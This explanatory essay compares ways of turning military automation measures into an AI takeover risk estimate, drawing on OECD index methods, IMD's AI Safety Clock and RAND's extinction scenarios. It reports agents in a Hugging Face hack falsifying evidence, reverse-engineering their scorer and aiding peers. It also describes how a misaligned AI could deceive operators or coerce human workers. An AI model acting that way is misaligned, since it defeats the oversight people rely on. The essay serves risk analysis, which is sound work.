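# Combining measures of military automation into an estimate of AI takeover risk

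## The five measures and what they are meant to show

Military automation is the transfer of work in armed forces from people to machines. It includes weapons that find and attack targets, software that proposes targets to an officer, and factories and repair shops with few workers. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over humans, in one state or worldwide, against human wishes. Armed forces have always needed many people, who could refuse orders. Replacing them with machines weakens that safeguard, so some researchers worry about automated armies if AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

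Suppose a government learns in a single year that its forces have bought more autonomous weapons, that a targeting staff has shrunk to a fraction of its old size, and that a contractor has opened a robotic munitions plant. Officials want to know whether these changes together make an AI takeover feasible, but there is no established method for finding out. Researchers have studied the parts (how operators behave, what drones can do, how much labor robots save) and, separately, how AI systems might escape control, but nobody has yet calibrated a scale that connects the two.

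### From the trigger to the factory

An automation measure is an observable quantity that shows how much of a military function runs without people. Five such measures cover most of what a military force does.

Autonomy is the extent to which a weapon finds, chooses and attacks targets without human input. The Pentagon's directive defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, select and engage targets with no further human intervention. ARI, an American advocacy group, noted in an April 2026 paper that several old systems can do this under defined conditions, including the Phalanx gun that protects ships and the Patriot air-defense system. Many newer weapons do not meet the definition. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that people remotely control most of the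 tens of thousands of drones on Ukraine's front lines, and that the drones do not really cooperate with one another. A simple count of autonomous weapons will therefore include missile defenses from the 1980s, whose automatic modes have seen little use in war. The share of attacks in which no person chose the target would be a better measure, though it doesn't show whether anyone can call the weapon back.

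Human control is the practical ability of people to understand, refuse, stop or reverse what a force does. Staff numbers don't reliably measure it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven Smart System, software that helps to identify targets in sensor data. With twenty people, the corps performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed over two thousand support staff. Labor fell by 99 percent, but control may or may not have fallen, because twenty officers can refuse a strike as well as two thousand can only if they have enough time and good information.

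Production labor is the human work that goes into building weapons, munitions and their parts. Civilian industry gives a rough idea of how much of this work machines can do. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, debated how soon machines could do without human labor altogether. Cotra's understanding was that manufacturers already make humanoid robots by the thousands or tens of thousands, but that the robots are not very useful yet. Even in almost fully automated factories, she said, someone still picks things up and puts them down. Visiting such a factory also does not reveal the human labor needed to supply it. Lee gave the example of a product that needs something from a mine in Chile. If one percent of the work at the mine requires a person, someone has to be in Chile.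 Output figures do not show how automated production is either, since a country can build millions of drones a year with a great deal of hand assembly or with very little.

Sustainment is the repair, fuel, power, spare parts and transport that keep a force working. Lee drew here on Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along sidewalks. Six years earlier he had thought they would soon be everywhere, but they still are not. He could not say exactly why, but he suspected some mix of reliability, repair, the human labor of upkeep and thin margins. He said a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days' use, while a human body can work for decades. Delivery robots do not come under fire, so they are only a loose guide to armies and probably understate the burden of sustainment. The example also leaves out stocks, which matter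 because a force with full fuel tanks and magazines can do a lot of damage before it needs repairs to keep going.

Integration is how far weapons, sensors and command systems are connected, so that one actor could direct them together. According to Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), an opinion essay by James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College, Maven joins hundreds of data sources in one system, and with an added language model it made it possible to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Lacey also reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found that one person could control 110 drones almost all of the time, and that China soon afterwards announced 200. But a system can pool data without controlling weapons. As ARI describes Maven, the algorithm brings up targets and people decide what to do with them. A misaligned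 AI inside such a system would see a great deal and could mislead many people, but whether it could fire weapons depends on its permissions, which a count of data feeds does not measure.

The five measures are not independent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that as AI systems take on more military functions, operations become too opaque and complex for meaningful human oversight to be practical. If that is right, greater autonomy and integration will reduce human control even where no rule has changed.

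### Control on paper and control in practice

Formal control means that the rules require a named person to approve the strike. Effective control means that the person could have changed the outcome. An operator who approves every machine suggestion meets the standard for formal control. If an operator approved 1,000 suggestions out of 1,000, the approval record would be the same whether the operator had checked every suggestion and found the machine right each time or had checked none of them. The difference would show only when the machine was wrong.

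A real case occurred in 2003, when a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado, a friendly aircraft, after its operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The Army then ordered crews to keep launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Later in the same war, a tactical director ordered launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare, and the command set off an automatic engagement that caused a second friendly-fire accident. He either did not know or did not remember that the order could have this effect.

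ARI concludes from this record that supervision under time pressure turns into rubber-stamping, and it wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defense. The five-second figure comes from research suggesting that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and that extra time helps until about seven. One of the cited studies tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, which is weak evidence for a weapons rule. ARI says that time alone is not enough, and that operators also need training, a readable interface and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

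There is evidence that the decay is not inevitable. Kahn and her colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target-identification task, then advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, then a chance to change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same experiment. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. This result is encouraging but limited, because the cadets were volunteers answering a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and they faced no real threat.

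A person can also be in control without touching the controls. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes catapult launches from US aircraft carriers, during which F/A-18 pilots must keep their hands off the stick because manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot still watches the sequence and remains responsible. The Navy knows this narrow task very well, and a good measure of human control would not count it as a loss of control. Kahn argues more broadly that placing a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, and the Patriot case supports her argument.

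Outsiders will find all this hard to score, because an analyst relying on press reports could defend either a high score or a low one. Lacey's essay repeats the report that Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants, produced targets so fast that commanders had 20 seconds to decide. Kahn and her colleagues think that early reports of seconds-long decisions were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its human commanders had chosen to accept. On Lacey's account, people had little effective control over each strike, while on the other account they exercised control earlier, when they set the rules of engagement.

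A military could test directly whether its operators have effective control of an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, mentions "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff depend too much on AI. A military could insert wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the operators reject. This would detect inattention, but it would be a weaker test against a misaligned AI, which could choose its falsehoods and could also supply the battlefield information that operators use to check them. For judging takeover risk, effective control probably requires some source of information that the AI does not handle.

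### Four kinds of number

A measure describes one function of a force, for example that a tenth of its repair and supply work would continue without people. A composite index combines several measures into one number by a stated rule, and a different rule gives a different number for the same force. A danger threshold is the level of military automation above which someone judges takeover risk unacceptable, given an assumed AI capability. Setting it requires deciding how much risk to accept, so two governments with identical data could reasonably set different thresholds. A probability is the chance that a defined event happens within a defined period.

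An index is not a probability of takeover, although people commonly misread it as one. With an index of 0.6, the chance of takeover could be close to zero if no existing AI system were able to exploit the force, or far above 60 percent if a very capable one were already at work inside it.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study whether smaller wars make AI catastrophes more likely. They warn that their probability words express confidence about the direction of a change, not its size, so an increase they call "highly likely" may be tiny. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 471*). Her percentage is an impression of how far the incident went towards a takeover, not a forecast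 that a takeover has even odds of happening. Unlike an index, it has no stated rule behind it.

### Opportunity and motive

The five measures mainly concern opportunity (whether a takeover could succeed if an AI attempted one) rather than motive (whether an AI would make the attempt).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a version of this distinction in discussing loss of control, which it defines as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. Three factors would have to be present: capabilities sufficient to undermine control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the AI access and opportunity. Propensity corresponds to motive, while capability and environment together make up opportunity. The five measures describe only the military part of the environment. A force could score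 near the top on all five without anyone knowing whether a given AI system can plan a campaign or hide its actions from the people who monitor it.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) also treats misalignment and capacity separately. It first assumes that an advanced AI is misaligned, then that it has the capacity to dominate humanity, and needs both assumptions to conclude that the AI would disempower people. Automated armed force could help make the assumption about capacity true, but it does not establish that the AI is misaligned.

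Evidence about motive comes from watching how AI systems behave, as in the recent Hugging Face incident. In the passages Clark quotes, the agents falsified evidence, tried to reverse-engineer the program that scored them, and often tried to help their "peers" when this brought no particular benefit to their own task. Cotra found the incident worse than she had expected in both the agents' motives and the feats they achieved, and counting drones, operators or factory robots would not have revealed either.

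The word "mainly" is there because opportunity and motive are not fully separate. An AI that weighs its chances has more reason to act when a takeover looks likely to work, so greater opportunity can strengthen the motive. Wartime pressure may also increase both. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that a state in a long conflict may rush less aligned systems into service, and may give AI systems work in intelligence, coordination and decision-making because it is short of people. Its automation scores would then rise along with the chance that the AI running its machines is misaligned. They call this the most speculative part of their work.

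For terrorism, the same paper gives a formula in which expected harm equals attempt rate times success rate times severity. The attempt rate roughly corresponds to motive and the success rate to opportunity. Because the terms are multiplied, a near-zero value for either one greatly reduces the expected harm. The paper declines to give a similar formula for loss of control, arguing that the mechanisms are too uncertain and that numbers would give false precision. Anyone who wants to turn military automation scores into a takeover probability has to answer that objection.

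### Two invented forces

Two hypothetical military forces, with made-up scores, help show where the methods of combining the measures differ. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and represents the share of a function that would continue without people. Human control is scored by its absence, so a higher score always means more automation.

| Measure | Force A (invented) | Force B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
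| Autonomy | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Absence of human control | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Production | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Sustainment | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Integration | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Force A would look alarming because its weapons choose most of their own targets, its officers could stop little of what it does, and one actor could direct nearly all of it. But nine-tenths of its repair, fuel and transport work would stop if its mechanics and drivers left. Force B has no comparable weakness or striking strength, since half of every function would continue without people.

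Which of the two is more dangerous depends partly on what a takeover requires. In January 2026, Cotra defined self-sufficient AI as AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labor, and Force A is nowhere near that. But she also thought AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. If she is right, Force A's mechanics might keep working for an AI that pays, deceives or threatens them, and the force's reliance on human labor would offer less protection than its score of 0.1 suggests.

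There are four competing views on how to judge danger from such scores. The weighted-index view is that one should weight each measure and combine them all into one number, which a government can track from year to year. The bottleneck view is that one should look for the human contribution whose absence would stop the force first, and give much less weight to the rest. The capability-first view is that what the AI can do matters more than how automated the army is, because a sufficiently capable system could obtain the people and machines it lacks on its own. The probability view is that one should break a takeover into steps and estimate the chance of each, using the five measures only as evidence about the steps they are relevant to.

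## The case for a weighted index

The five measures will rarely all move at the same speed, or even in the same direction, but officials still have to decide whether the danger has grown since last year. They cannot wait for researchers to settle how an AI takeover would work. Supporters of a weighted index think officials should score each measure, fix its weight in advance, and add up the weighted scores. These supporters have to borrow their arguments from fields where indexes are common, such as economic competitiveness and sustainable development.

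Anyone who acts on several signals is already weighting them. An adviser who tells a minister that a new munitions plant matters less than a shrinking targeting staff has weighted the two, but the minister can't see the weights, and next year's adviser may use different ones. If the government publishes its weights, a critic who thinks repair crews deserve more can change that number, recompute the index and see whether the conclusion still holds. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) lists accountability among the advantages of such indexes, and also notes that one number is easier to read than many.

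An index can also show whether a force is becoming more automated, even when the index's level means little. Suppose that over the past year the invented Force A's scores rose from 0.8 to 0.9 for autonomy, 0.7 to 0.8 for absence of human control, 0.6 to 0.7 for production and 0.8 to 0.9 for integration, while its score for sustainment stayed at 0.1. The simple average would rise from 0.60 to 0.68. Other weights would give different figures, but none could produce a fall, because no score fell. Officials who disagree about every weight could therefore still agree that the force had become more automated.

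The OECD treats composite indexes as a way to start a discussion and warns that they tempt policymakers into simplistic conclusions. It also quotes a summary of the long dispute between "aggregators" and "non-aggregators". Aggregators think a single figure can capture something real and will attract the attention of the press and politicians. Non-aggregators would stop at the list of separate measures because they consider the weights arbitrary. The non-aggregators have a strong case in fields where nobody knows how the parts combine, such as military automation.

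### From raw data to one number

The OECD handbook divides the work of building an index into ten steps. The steps that most affect an index of military automation are choosing the measures, putting them on one scale, weighting them, combining them, and testing how much the result depends on those choices.

Measures should follow from a definition because, as the handbook puts it, "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". One of its examples is an innovation index that adds research spending, an input, to new products, an output, although only the output shows how well a country innovates. A defense ministry would make the same mistake if it counted its spending on drones. The share of attacks in which no person chose the target is an output, but that figure is much harder to obtain.

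The OECD also advises scaling measures by size, so that analysts can compare large countries with small ones. The invented scores are already shares of a function, which makes the two forces comparable but leaves out how big they are. A coast guard with twelve fully automated boats could score 1 on every measure and still be too small to conquer a country. Anyone using an index of shares therefore needs a separate figure for the size of the force.

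Some scores will be missing, often not at random. In the OECD's example, households with high incomes are less likely to report them. A state with a highly automated army likewise has reasons to keep this secret, and analysts have no statistical test for whether the gaps in the data follow such a pattern. Filling each gap with the average of the other countries would give the most secretive forces average scores, even if they were highly automated.

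Raw measures come in different units, such as drones per operator or days without resupply, so the analyst has to normalise them, which means converting them to a common scale. One method, min-max, subtracts the lowest value in the data and divides by the range:

normalised score = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

On each measure, the lowest-scoring force gets 0 and the highest gets 1. If Forces A and B were the only ones in the data, A would get 1 on four measures and 0 on sustainment, and B would get the reverse. With equal weights, A would then score 0.8 and B 0.2, a far wider gap than the one between their original scores.

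Min-max scores are also relative, which makes them a poor guide to takeover risk. If every state automated its forces by the same amount over ten years, neither scores recalculated each year nor a ranking of the states would change. Measuring against a fixed reference point, as the invented scores do, avoids this problem.

The simplest way to combine the scores is the weighted mean:

I = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the score on measure i, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. With five equal weights of 0.2, Force A scores 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.68. Force B, which has 0.5 on every measure, scores 0.50.

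The OECD points out that the weights in a weighted mean act as rates of exchange between measures, although people usually read them as importance. If Force B's autonomy rose from 0.5 to 0.7 while its sustainment fell from 0.5 to 0.3, its index with equal weights would stay at 0.50. That would be right only if the extra autonomy added exactly as much takeover risk as the extra dependence on mechanics and drivers removed. If sustainment had twice the weight of autonomy, autonomy would have to rise by 0.4 to make up for the same loss. Statisticians can add cars to haircuts when they compute gross domestic product because prices supply the rate of exchange. Nobody knows the rate between autonomy and sustainment, and there is no record of past AI takeovers from which to estimate it.

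### Where the weights could come from

Force A's one low score makes it easy to see how much depends on the weights. Give sustainment a weight of w and let the other four measures share the rest equally. A's other four scores average 0.825, so its index is:

I = 0.825(1 − w) + 0.1w = 0.825 − 0.725w

Force B scores 0.50 whatever the weights, because all its scores are the same. The two forces tie when w is about 0.45, and B ranks higher when w is larger. An analyst who believes that an AI could not hold power without automating repair and supply might well choose a weight above 0.45. One who shares Cotra's view that AI systems could plausibly take over while still depending on human workers would choose a much lower weight.

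Most composite indexes use equal weights, according to the OECD. The apparent neutrality of equal weights may only disguise the fact that nobody knows what the weights should be. Equal weighting also makes the weight of each part of the subject depend on how many measures the analyst divides it into. If the analyst splits sustainment into repair, fuel, power, spare parts and transport, and scores each at 0.1 for Force A, the index has nine measures and sustainment gets five-ninths of the weight. Force A's score drops from 0.68 to 0.42, below Force B's, even though the force hasn't changed.

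Overlap between measures causes a related problem. Autonomy, integration and the absence of human control may well rise together. If the three scores largely reflect one development, equal weights count it three times and give it 60 percent of the index. Merging them into one group, with the same weight as production and sustainment, lowers A to 0.56.

Statistics alone cannot settle whether to merge two measures. The OECD describes an index of e-business in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The OECD still leaves open whether the two measure the same thing. Weapons' autonomy and human control over them might be just as closely correlated, but a weapon that picks its own targets poses a different danger if nobody can recall it.

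A ministry could instead ask experts to set the weights. In the budget allocation method, each expert distributes a fixed number of points, say 100, over the measures. The OECD considers this best for at most ten or twelve measures, because a longer list puts too much mental strain on the experts, so five would be manageable. The method assumes that the experts understand how each measure contributes to the danger, and averaging their answers hides any disagreement about this. Suppose one expert gives sustainment 60 points and another gives it 10, and both spread the rest evenly. Force A scores 0.39 with the first expert's weights and ranks below Force B, but it scores 0.75 with the second expert's weights and ranks far above. Averaging the two gives sustainment a weight of 0.35 and Force A a score of 0.57, which neither expert would defend. The ministry would inform the public better by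 publishing both results.

Analysts sometimes give more weight to measures with reliable data, but the OECD warns that this can favor whatever data is easy to get. A published inventory of drones would then count for much more than effective human control, which outsiders can barely observe but which may matter more.

### What statistical weights measure

Statistical methods seem to avoid these judgments because they derive the weights from the data. The best known is principal components analysis, which finds the first principal component, the weighted sum of the measures that varies most from one force to another. It gives large weights to measures that rise and fall together and a small weight to a measure that varies independently of the others.

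In a hypothetical dataset of fifty forces, autonomy, absence of human control, production and integration each have a correlation of 0.7 with one another, and sustainment has no correlation with any of them. If an analyst standardises the measures so that each varies equally, the first principal component captures 62 percent of the total variation. It gives equal weight to the four correlated measures and none to sustainment. An index with those weights gives Force A a score of 0.825, which is also the result of setting w to zero in the formula above.

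That zero means that, among these fifty forces, the autonomy of a force's weapons does not help predict how automated its repair shops are. It does not measure whether mechanics could stop a takeover. If all fifty forces depended on human mechanics to the same degree, sustainment would not vary and the method could give it no weight, even though those mechanics might be the main thing preventing any of the forces from operating without people. The four correlated measures might also move together simply because rich countries buy more of everything, in which case the first component would be closer to a measure of wealth than of danger.

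The OECD likewise notes that correlations do not necessarily reflect how much each indicator influences what an index is meant to measure. It adds that the results of correlation-based methods are sensitive to outliers and data revisions, and it advises against using these methods when there are few cases relative to the number of indicators. Few militaries are likely to publish scores on all five measures, so this warning applies here. The methods are still useful for finding overlaps, such as the possible triple counting of autonomy, control and integration, but someone has to decide what to do about them. The OECD concludes that weights are "essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them.

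### Testing how much the choices matter

Since the weights are open to dispute, an honest index needs a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies the choices and reports how the results change. For the two invented forces it is possible to consider every set of weights at once. Force A scores higher than Force B whenever

0.4w₁ + 0.3w₂ + 0.2w₃ + 0.4w₅ > 0.4w₄

where the weights follow the order autonomy, absence of human control, production, sustainment and integration. If every set of weights that adds up to 1 is equally likely, this holds in 19 cases out of 21, or about 90 percent.

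A leads under 90 percent of the possible weights because it scores higher on four of the five measures. A supporter of the index could reasonably call that ranking robust, but the calculation contains no information about takeovers. Someone who thinks sustainment is decisive would choose weights from the other 10 percent, and the different result under most other weights doesn't show that this person is wrong. The 90 percent figure also depends on a judgment that every set of weights is equally likely.

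A force's index score is less stable than its ranking. Suppose the government orders a review of any force that scores 0.6 or more. Raising the sustainment weight from 0.30 to 0.32 lowers Force A's score from 0.61 to 0.59, so it would no longer be reviewed. Few experts could justify choosing one weight over the other.

The scores are also uncertain. Analysts might defend any score from 0.3 to 0.9 for the absence of human control in Force A. With equal weights, that disagreement moves the index between 0.58 and 0.70. The rise from 0.60 to 0.68 in the earlier example is smaller than this range, so a change of scorer could have produced all of it. A series shows the direction of change reliably only if scorers apply the same definitions every year. Preferably, they would also rescore some old cases to check that they do.

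### The AI Safety Clock

The nearest existing instrument is the *AI Safety Clock*, which covers AI in general rather than armed forces. IMD, a Swiss business school, uses it to track the risk of uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, meaning highly capable AI systems that act without human oversight and could do significant harm. Midnight is the point at which such a system could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned. IMD launched the clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight, and Michael Wade, who directs the center behind it, said then that the world was moving from medium to high risk but was not past the point of no return (IMD, 2024).

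The clock has three dimensions. Sophistication is how well AI systems reason and solve problems, autonomy is how far they function without human input, and execution is their ability to act on the physical world, including through infrastructure, social networks and weapons. Military automation is therefore only part of one dimension, and "autonomy" here refers to AI systems in general, including office software. No dimension is devoted to who repairs and supplies the machines. IMD gets its data from a dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, which it supplements with desk research and expert opinion. It also considers laws and AI companies' safety policies, so stronger regulation could in principle slow the clock or turn it back.

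| Date | Minutes to midnight | Some of the developments IMD cited |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid progress in language models, early AI agents, little physical reach |
| December 2024 | 26 | Better agents, open-source models, closer ties between AI companies and defense |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap and powerful open models, US deregulation, companies putting speed before safety |
| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5, agents at work across whole companies, growing use of AI in weapons |
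| March 2026 | 18 | Agents in mainstream products, humanoid robots, the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy |

The clock still stood at 18 minutes to midnight in early September 2026. When it announced the clock's first move, IMD (2024) explained that the scale starts at 11 pm, so the whole range is 60 minutes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reading has risen from 0.52 to 0.70.

IMD explains its method in general terms, without weights or a formula. Critics therefore can't change a weight and recompute the result, which supporters claim is the main advantage of an index. In explaining the clock's two-minute move in March 2026, IMD (2026) mentioned that Ukraine's drone production had grown from 2.2 million in 2024 to 4.5 million in 2025, and that autonomous navigation had raised the drones' strike success from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. It also mentioned job cuts at the payments company Block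 and a series of large chip deals. A reader can't tell how much of the move, if any, was due to the drones. The drone figures also don't show how many attacks went ahead without a person choosing the target, since a drone can steer itself to a target that a human operator has picked.

The definitions have also varied slightly. In December 2024, IMD described the third factor as the links between AI and critical infrastructure, which is narrower than acting on the physical world. If a dimension's definition changes between readings, some of the difference between them may come from the new definition.

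IMD modeled its AI Safety Clock on the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has used since 1947 to express how close humanity is to destroying itself. The Telegraph India's *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse* reports that critics have dismissed the Doomsday Clock as a stunt based on subjective assessments, and that others think its repeated warnings could lead people to ignore a real one. The Doomsday Clock has moved in both directions, however, and stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, after the United States and the Soviet Union signed an arms-control treaty. All four moves of the AI Safety Clock have been towards midnight. That may be correct, given how fast AI has advanced, but it means nobody has yet seen what would make IMD turn the clock back.

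IMD (2025) calls its clock a signal of trends, so a reading of 18 minutes does not give a date for disaster or mean that its probability is 70 percent. "We do not claim to predict uncontrolled AGI", IMD writes, and it compares such predictions to betting on a lottery for which there may be no ticket.

The clock has been slow to reflect trends. Its readings have come two to seven months apart. In March 2026 IMD said the clock's next move would probably depend less on another powerful model than on whether AI crossed certain thresholds, such as models coordinating with other AI systems. That summer, AI agents involved in the hacking of Hugging Face tried to help their "peers", but the reading had not changed by early September. IMD may have judged the incident unimportant or may simply not have updated the clock, and outsiders cannot tell which without a published rule. A government that wants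 an early warning would need fixed dates for new readings as well as fixed weights.

IMD's explanation of its third dimension also fits badly with a weighted mean. IMD argues that even a highly sophisticated and autonomous AI poses only a limited risk if it cannot carry out its plans in the real world. If such a system scored 1 on sophistication, 1 on autonomy and 0 on execution, its equally weighted mean would be 0.67. On IMD's scale, that is 20 minutes to midnight, the clock's actual reading in September 2025.

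## The case for looking at the tightest bottleneck

An equally weighted mean gives two-thirds of the maximum score to an AI that reasons perfectly and needs no supervision but cannot affect the physical world. Supporters of the bottleneck view would give it zero. Their reasoning applies even more clearly to armies, because a drone without fuel cannot fly, however good its targeting software is. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a paper on autonomous cyberweapons, notes that even if humans lost control of autonomous weapons, the physical machines would still depend on logistics. If a force needs every one of its functions, progress on four of them cannot make up for dependence on people for the fifth. The analyst should then look for the tightest bottleneck, the human contribution whose absence would stop the force first.

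### The lowest score

The simplest rule that fits this view gives a force its lowest score:

I = min(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅)

Under the minimum rule, the invented Force A scores 0.1, because people do nine-tenths of its repair and supply work, and Force B scores 0.5. This reverses the ranking under the equally weighted mean, where Force A led by 0.68 to 0.50.

The minimum also corresponds to something physical about a force, unlike the mean, which is 0.68 for Force A. Suppose Force A has 1,000 drones, and each needs the same amount of every function to stay in service. If the mechanics and drivers leave, a tenth of the upkeep continues, which is enough for 100 drones. The other 900 stop flying as they break down or run out of fuel, and better targeting software won't return them to service.

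The rule is clear, but it ignores four of the five scores. A force that scored 0.1 on everything would get the same result as Force A. If engineers solved robotic repair and supply, Force A's score would jump to 0.7, the level of its next-lowest function, while the other force would stay at 0.1. Officials who watched only the minimum would see no change for years and then a sudden jump. Any error in the lowest score also carries over in full to the result, because the rule doesn't average it with the other scores.

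Counting the same thing several times doesn't change the result under the minimum rule. Splitting sustainment into five measures that each score 0.1 cut Force A's mean from 0.68 to 0.42 but left its minimum at 0.1. Dividing a measure more finely can still lower the minimum if the parts score differently. If four parts of sustainment scored 0.125 and the fifth, the supply of power, scored zero, sustainment would still average 0.1, but the minimum would fall to zero. An analyst who divides a force finely enough will probably find some task that only people do, which would score zero.

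The geometric mean is a compromise. It multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

I = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₅^w₅

With equal weights, the geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores, or 0.54 for Force A and 0.50 for Force B. A zero on any measure makes the index zero, but a low score above zero only lowers it. The index also rises more when the weakest function improves than when another function improves by the same amount. If Force A's sustainment rose from 0.1 to 0.2, its index would rise from 0.54 to 0.62. If its autonomy rose from 0.9 to 1, the index would rise only to 0.55. The equally weighted arithmetic mean would rise by 0.02 in both cases.

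Force A's narrow lead under the geometric mean depends on the weights. With the other four measures weighted equally, Force B takes the lead if sustainment's weight rises from an equal share of 0.2 to more than about 0.24. Under the ordinary mean, that weight had to exceed about 0.45.

### How far one function can replace another

The weighted mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all belong to one family of formulas:

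I = (Σ wᵢxᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) sets how far one function can replace another. At ρ = 1 the formula is the weighted mean, which trades one measure for another at a fixed rate. As ρ approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Economists call this formula the constant elasticity of substitution function and use it to describe how far machines can replace workers in producing goods.

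| ρ | Rule | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighted mean | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0 (limit) | Geometric mean | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| −5 | No common name | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| −∞ (limit) | Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, the forces tie when ρ is about −0.2. Whether someone ranks Force A as more dangerous than Force B therefore depends on whether they assume, perhaps without realising it, that Force A's other strengths can replace a good part of the missing mechanics.

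ρ is easier to test than the weights, because it describes how a force works when part of it is missing, while the weights largely reflect judgments about how much each function matters. A military could gather some evidence about ρ by sending the mechanics home during an exercise and recording how many drones still fly each week. The weights also matter less as ρ falls, and in the limit, where the combined score equals the lowest individual score, they have no effect as long as none of them is zero.

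A single value of ρ is still too crude, because some functions can replace each other and others can't. A force with a factory that makes cheap drones can make up for a shortage of mechanics by throwing broken drones away. When Cotra and Lee debated self-sufficient AI, Lee granted that an AI needing only about a thousand robot bodies could manage with ones that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. But no amount of autonomy makes up for a lack of fuel. An analyst could first average production and sustainment, then take the minimum of that average and the other three scores. Force A would get 0.4, well above its plain minimum but still below Force B.

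### RAND's four requirements for extinction

In May 2025, the American think tank RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which applies all-or-nothing reasoning to human extinction, an outcome worse than takeover. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and together they tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

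In the first of the team's three scenarios, an AI launches every nuclear warhead in the world, more than 12,000 in total. Vermeer writes that people are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

The second scenario is a pandemic. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The researchers thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 percent lethality, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article that quotes the study at length, reports that the researchers could not show this was a likely extinction risk, but could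 not rule it out either.

The third scenario is deliberate heating of the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat and said it could falsify their hypothesis. The Sociable notes that they also found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

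They drew four requirements from the scenarios. The AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection. Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, which is equivalent to the minimum rule. An AI that fully met three requirements and failed one would have a mean score of 0.75 and a minimum of zero.

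The five automation measures cover only two of the four items on this list. Integration, autonomy and weak human control affect whether an AI could control physical systems, and production and sustainment affect whether it could do without maintainers. The other two items, the AI's objective and its ability to persuade, concern the AI itself, so even perfect data about an army would not measure them.

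The study's scenarios also suggest that the minimum rule fits some parts of the problem better than others. The researchers observed that a pathogen might not need to stay more than 99 percent lethal if an AI also launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centers. So one weapon can make up for another's weakness, even if nothing can make up for a missing requirement. Three people drew up the list of requirements by reasoning about three scenarios, with no past cases to check it against, and a fourth scenario could have produced a different list. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

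### Why takeover needs less than extinction

The third requirement depends largely on the choice of extinction as the standard. An AI that kills everyone also kills the people who maintain it. The RAND researchers reasoned that once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure on which AI now depends "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that wanted control over living people would have no reason to kill those who run the power stations.

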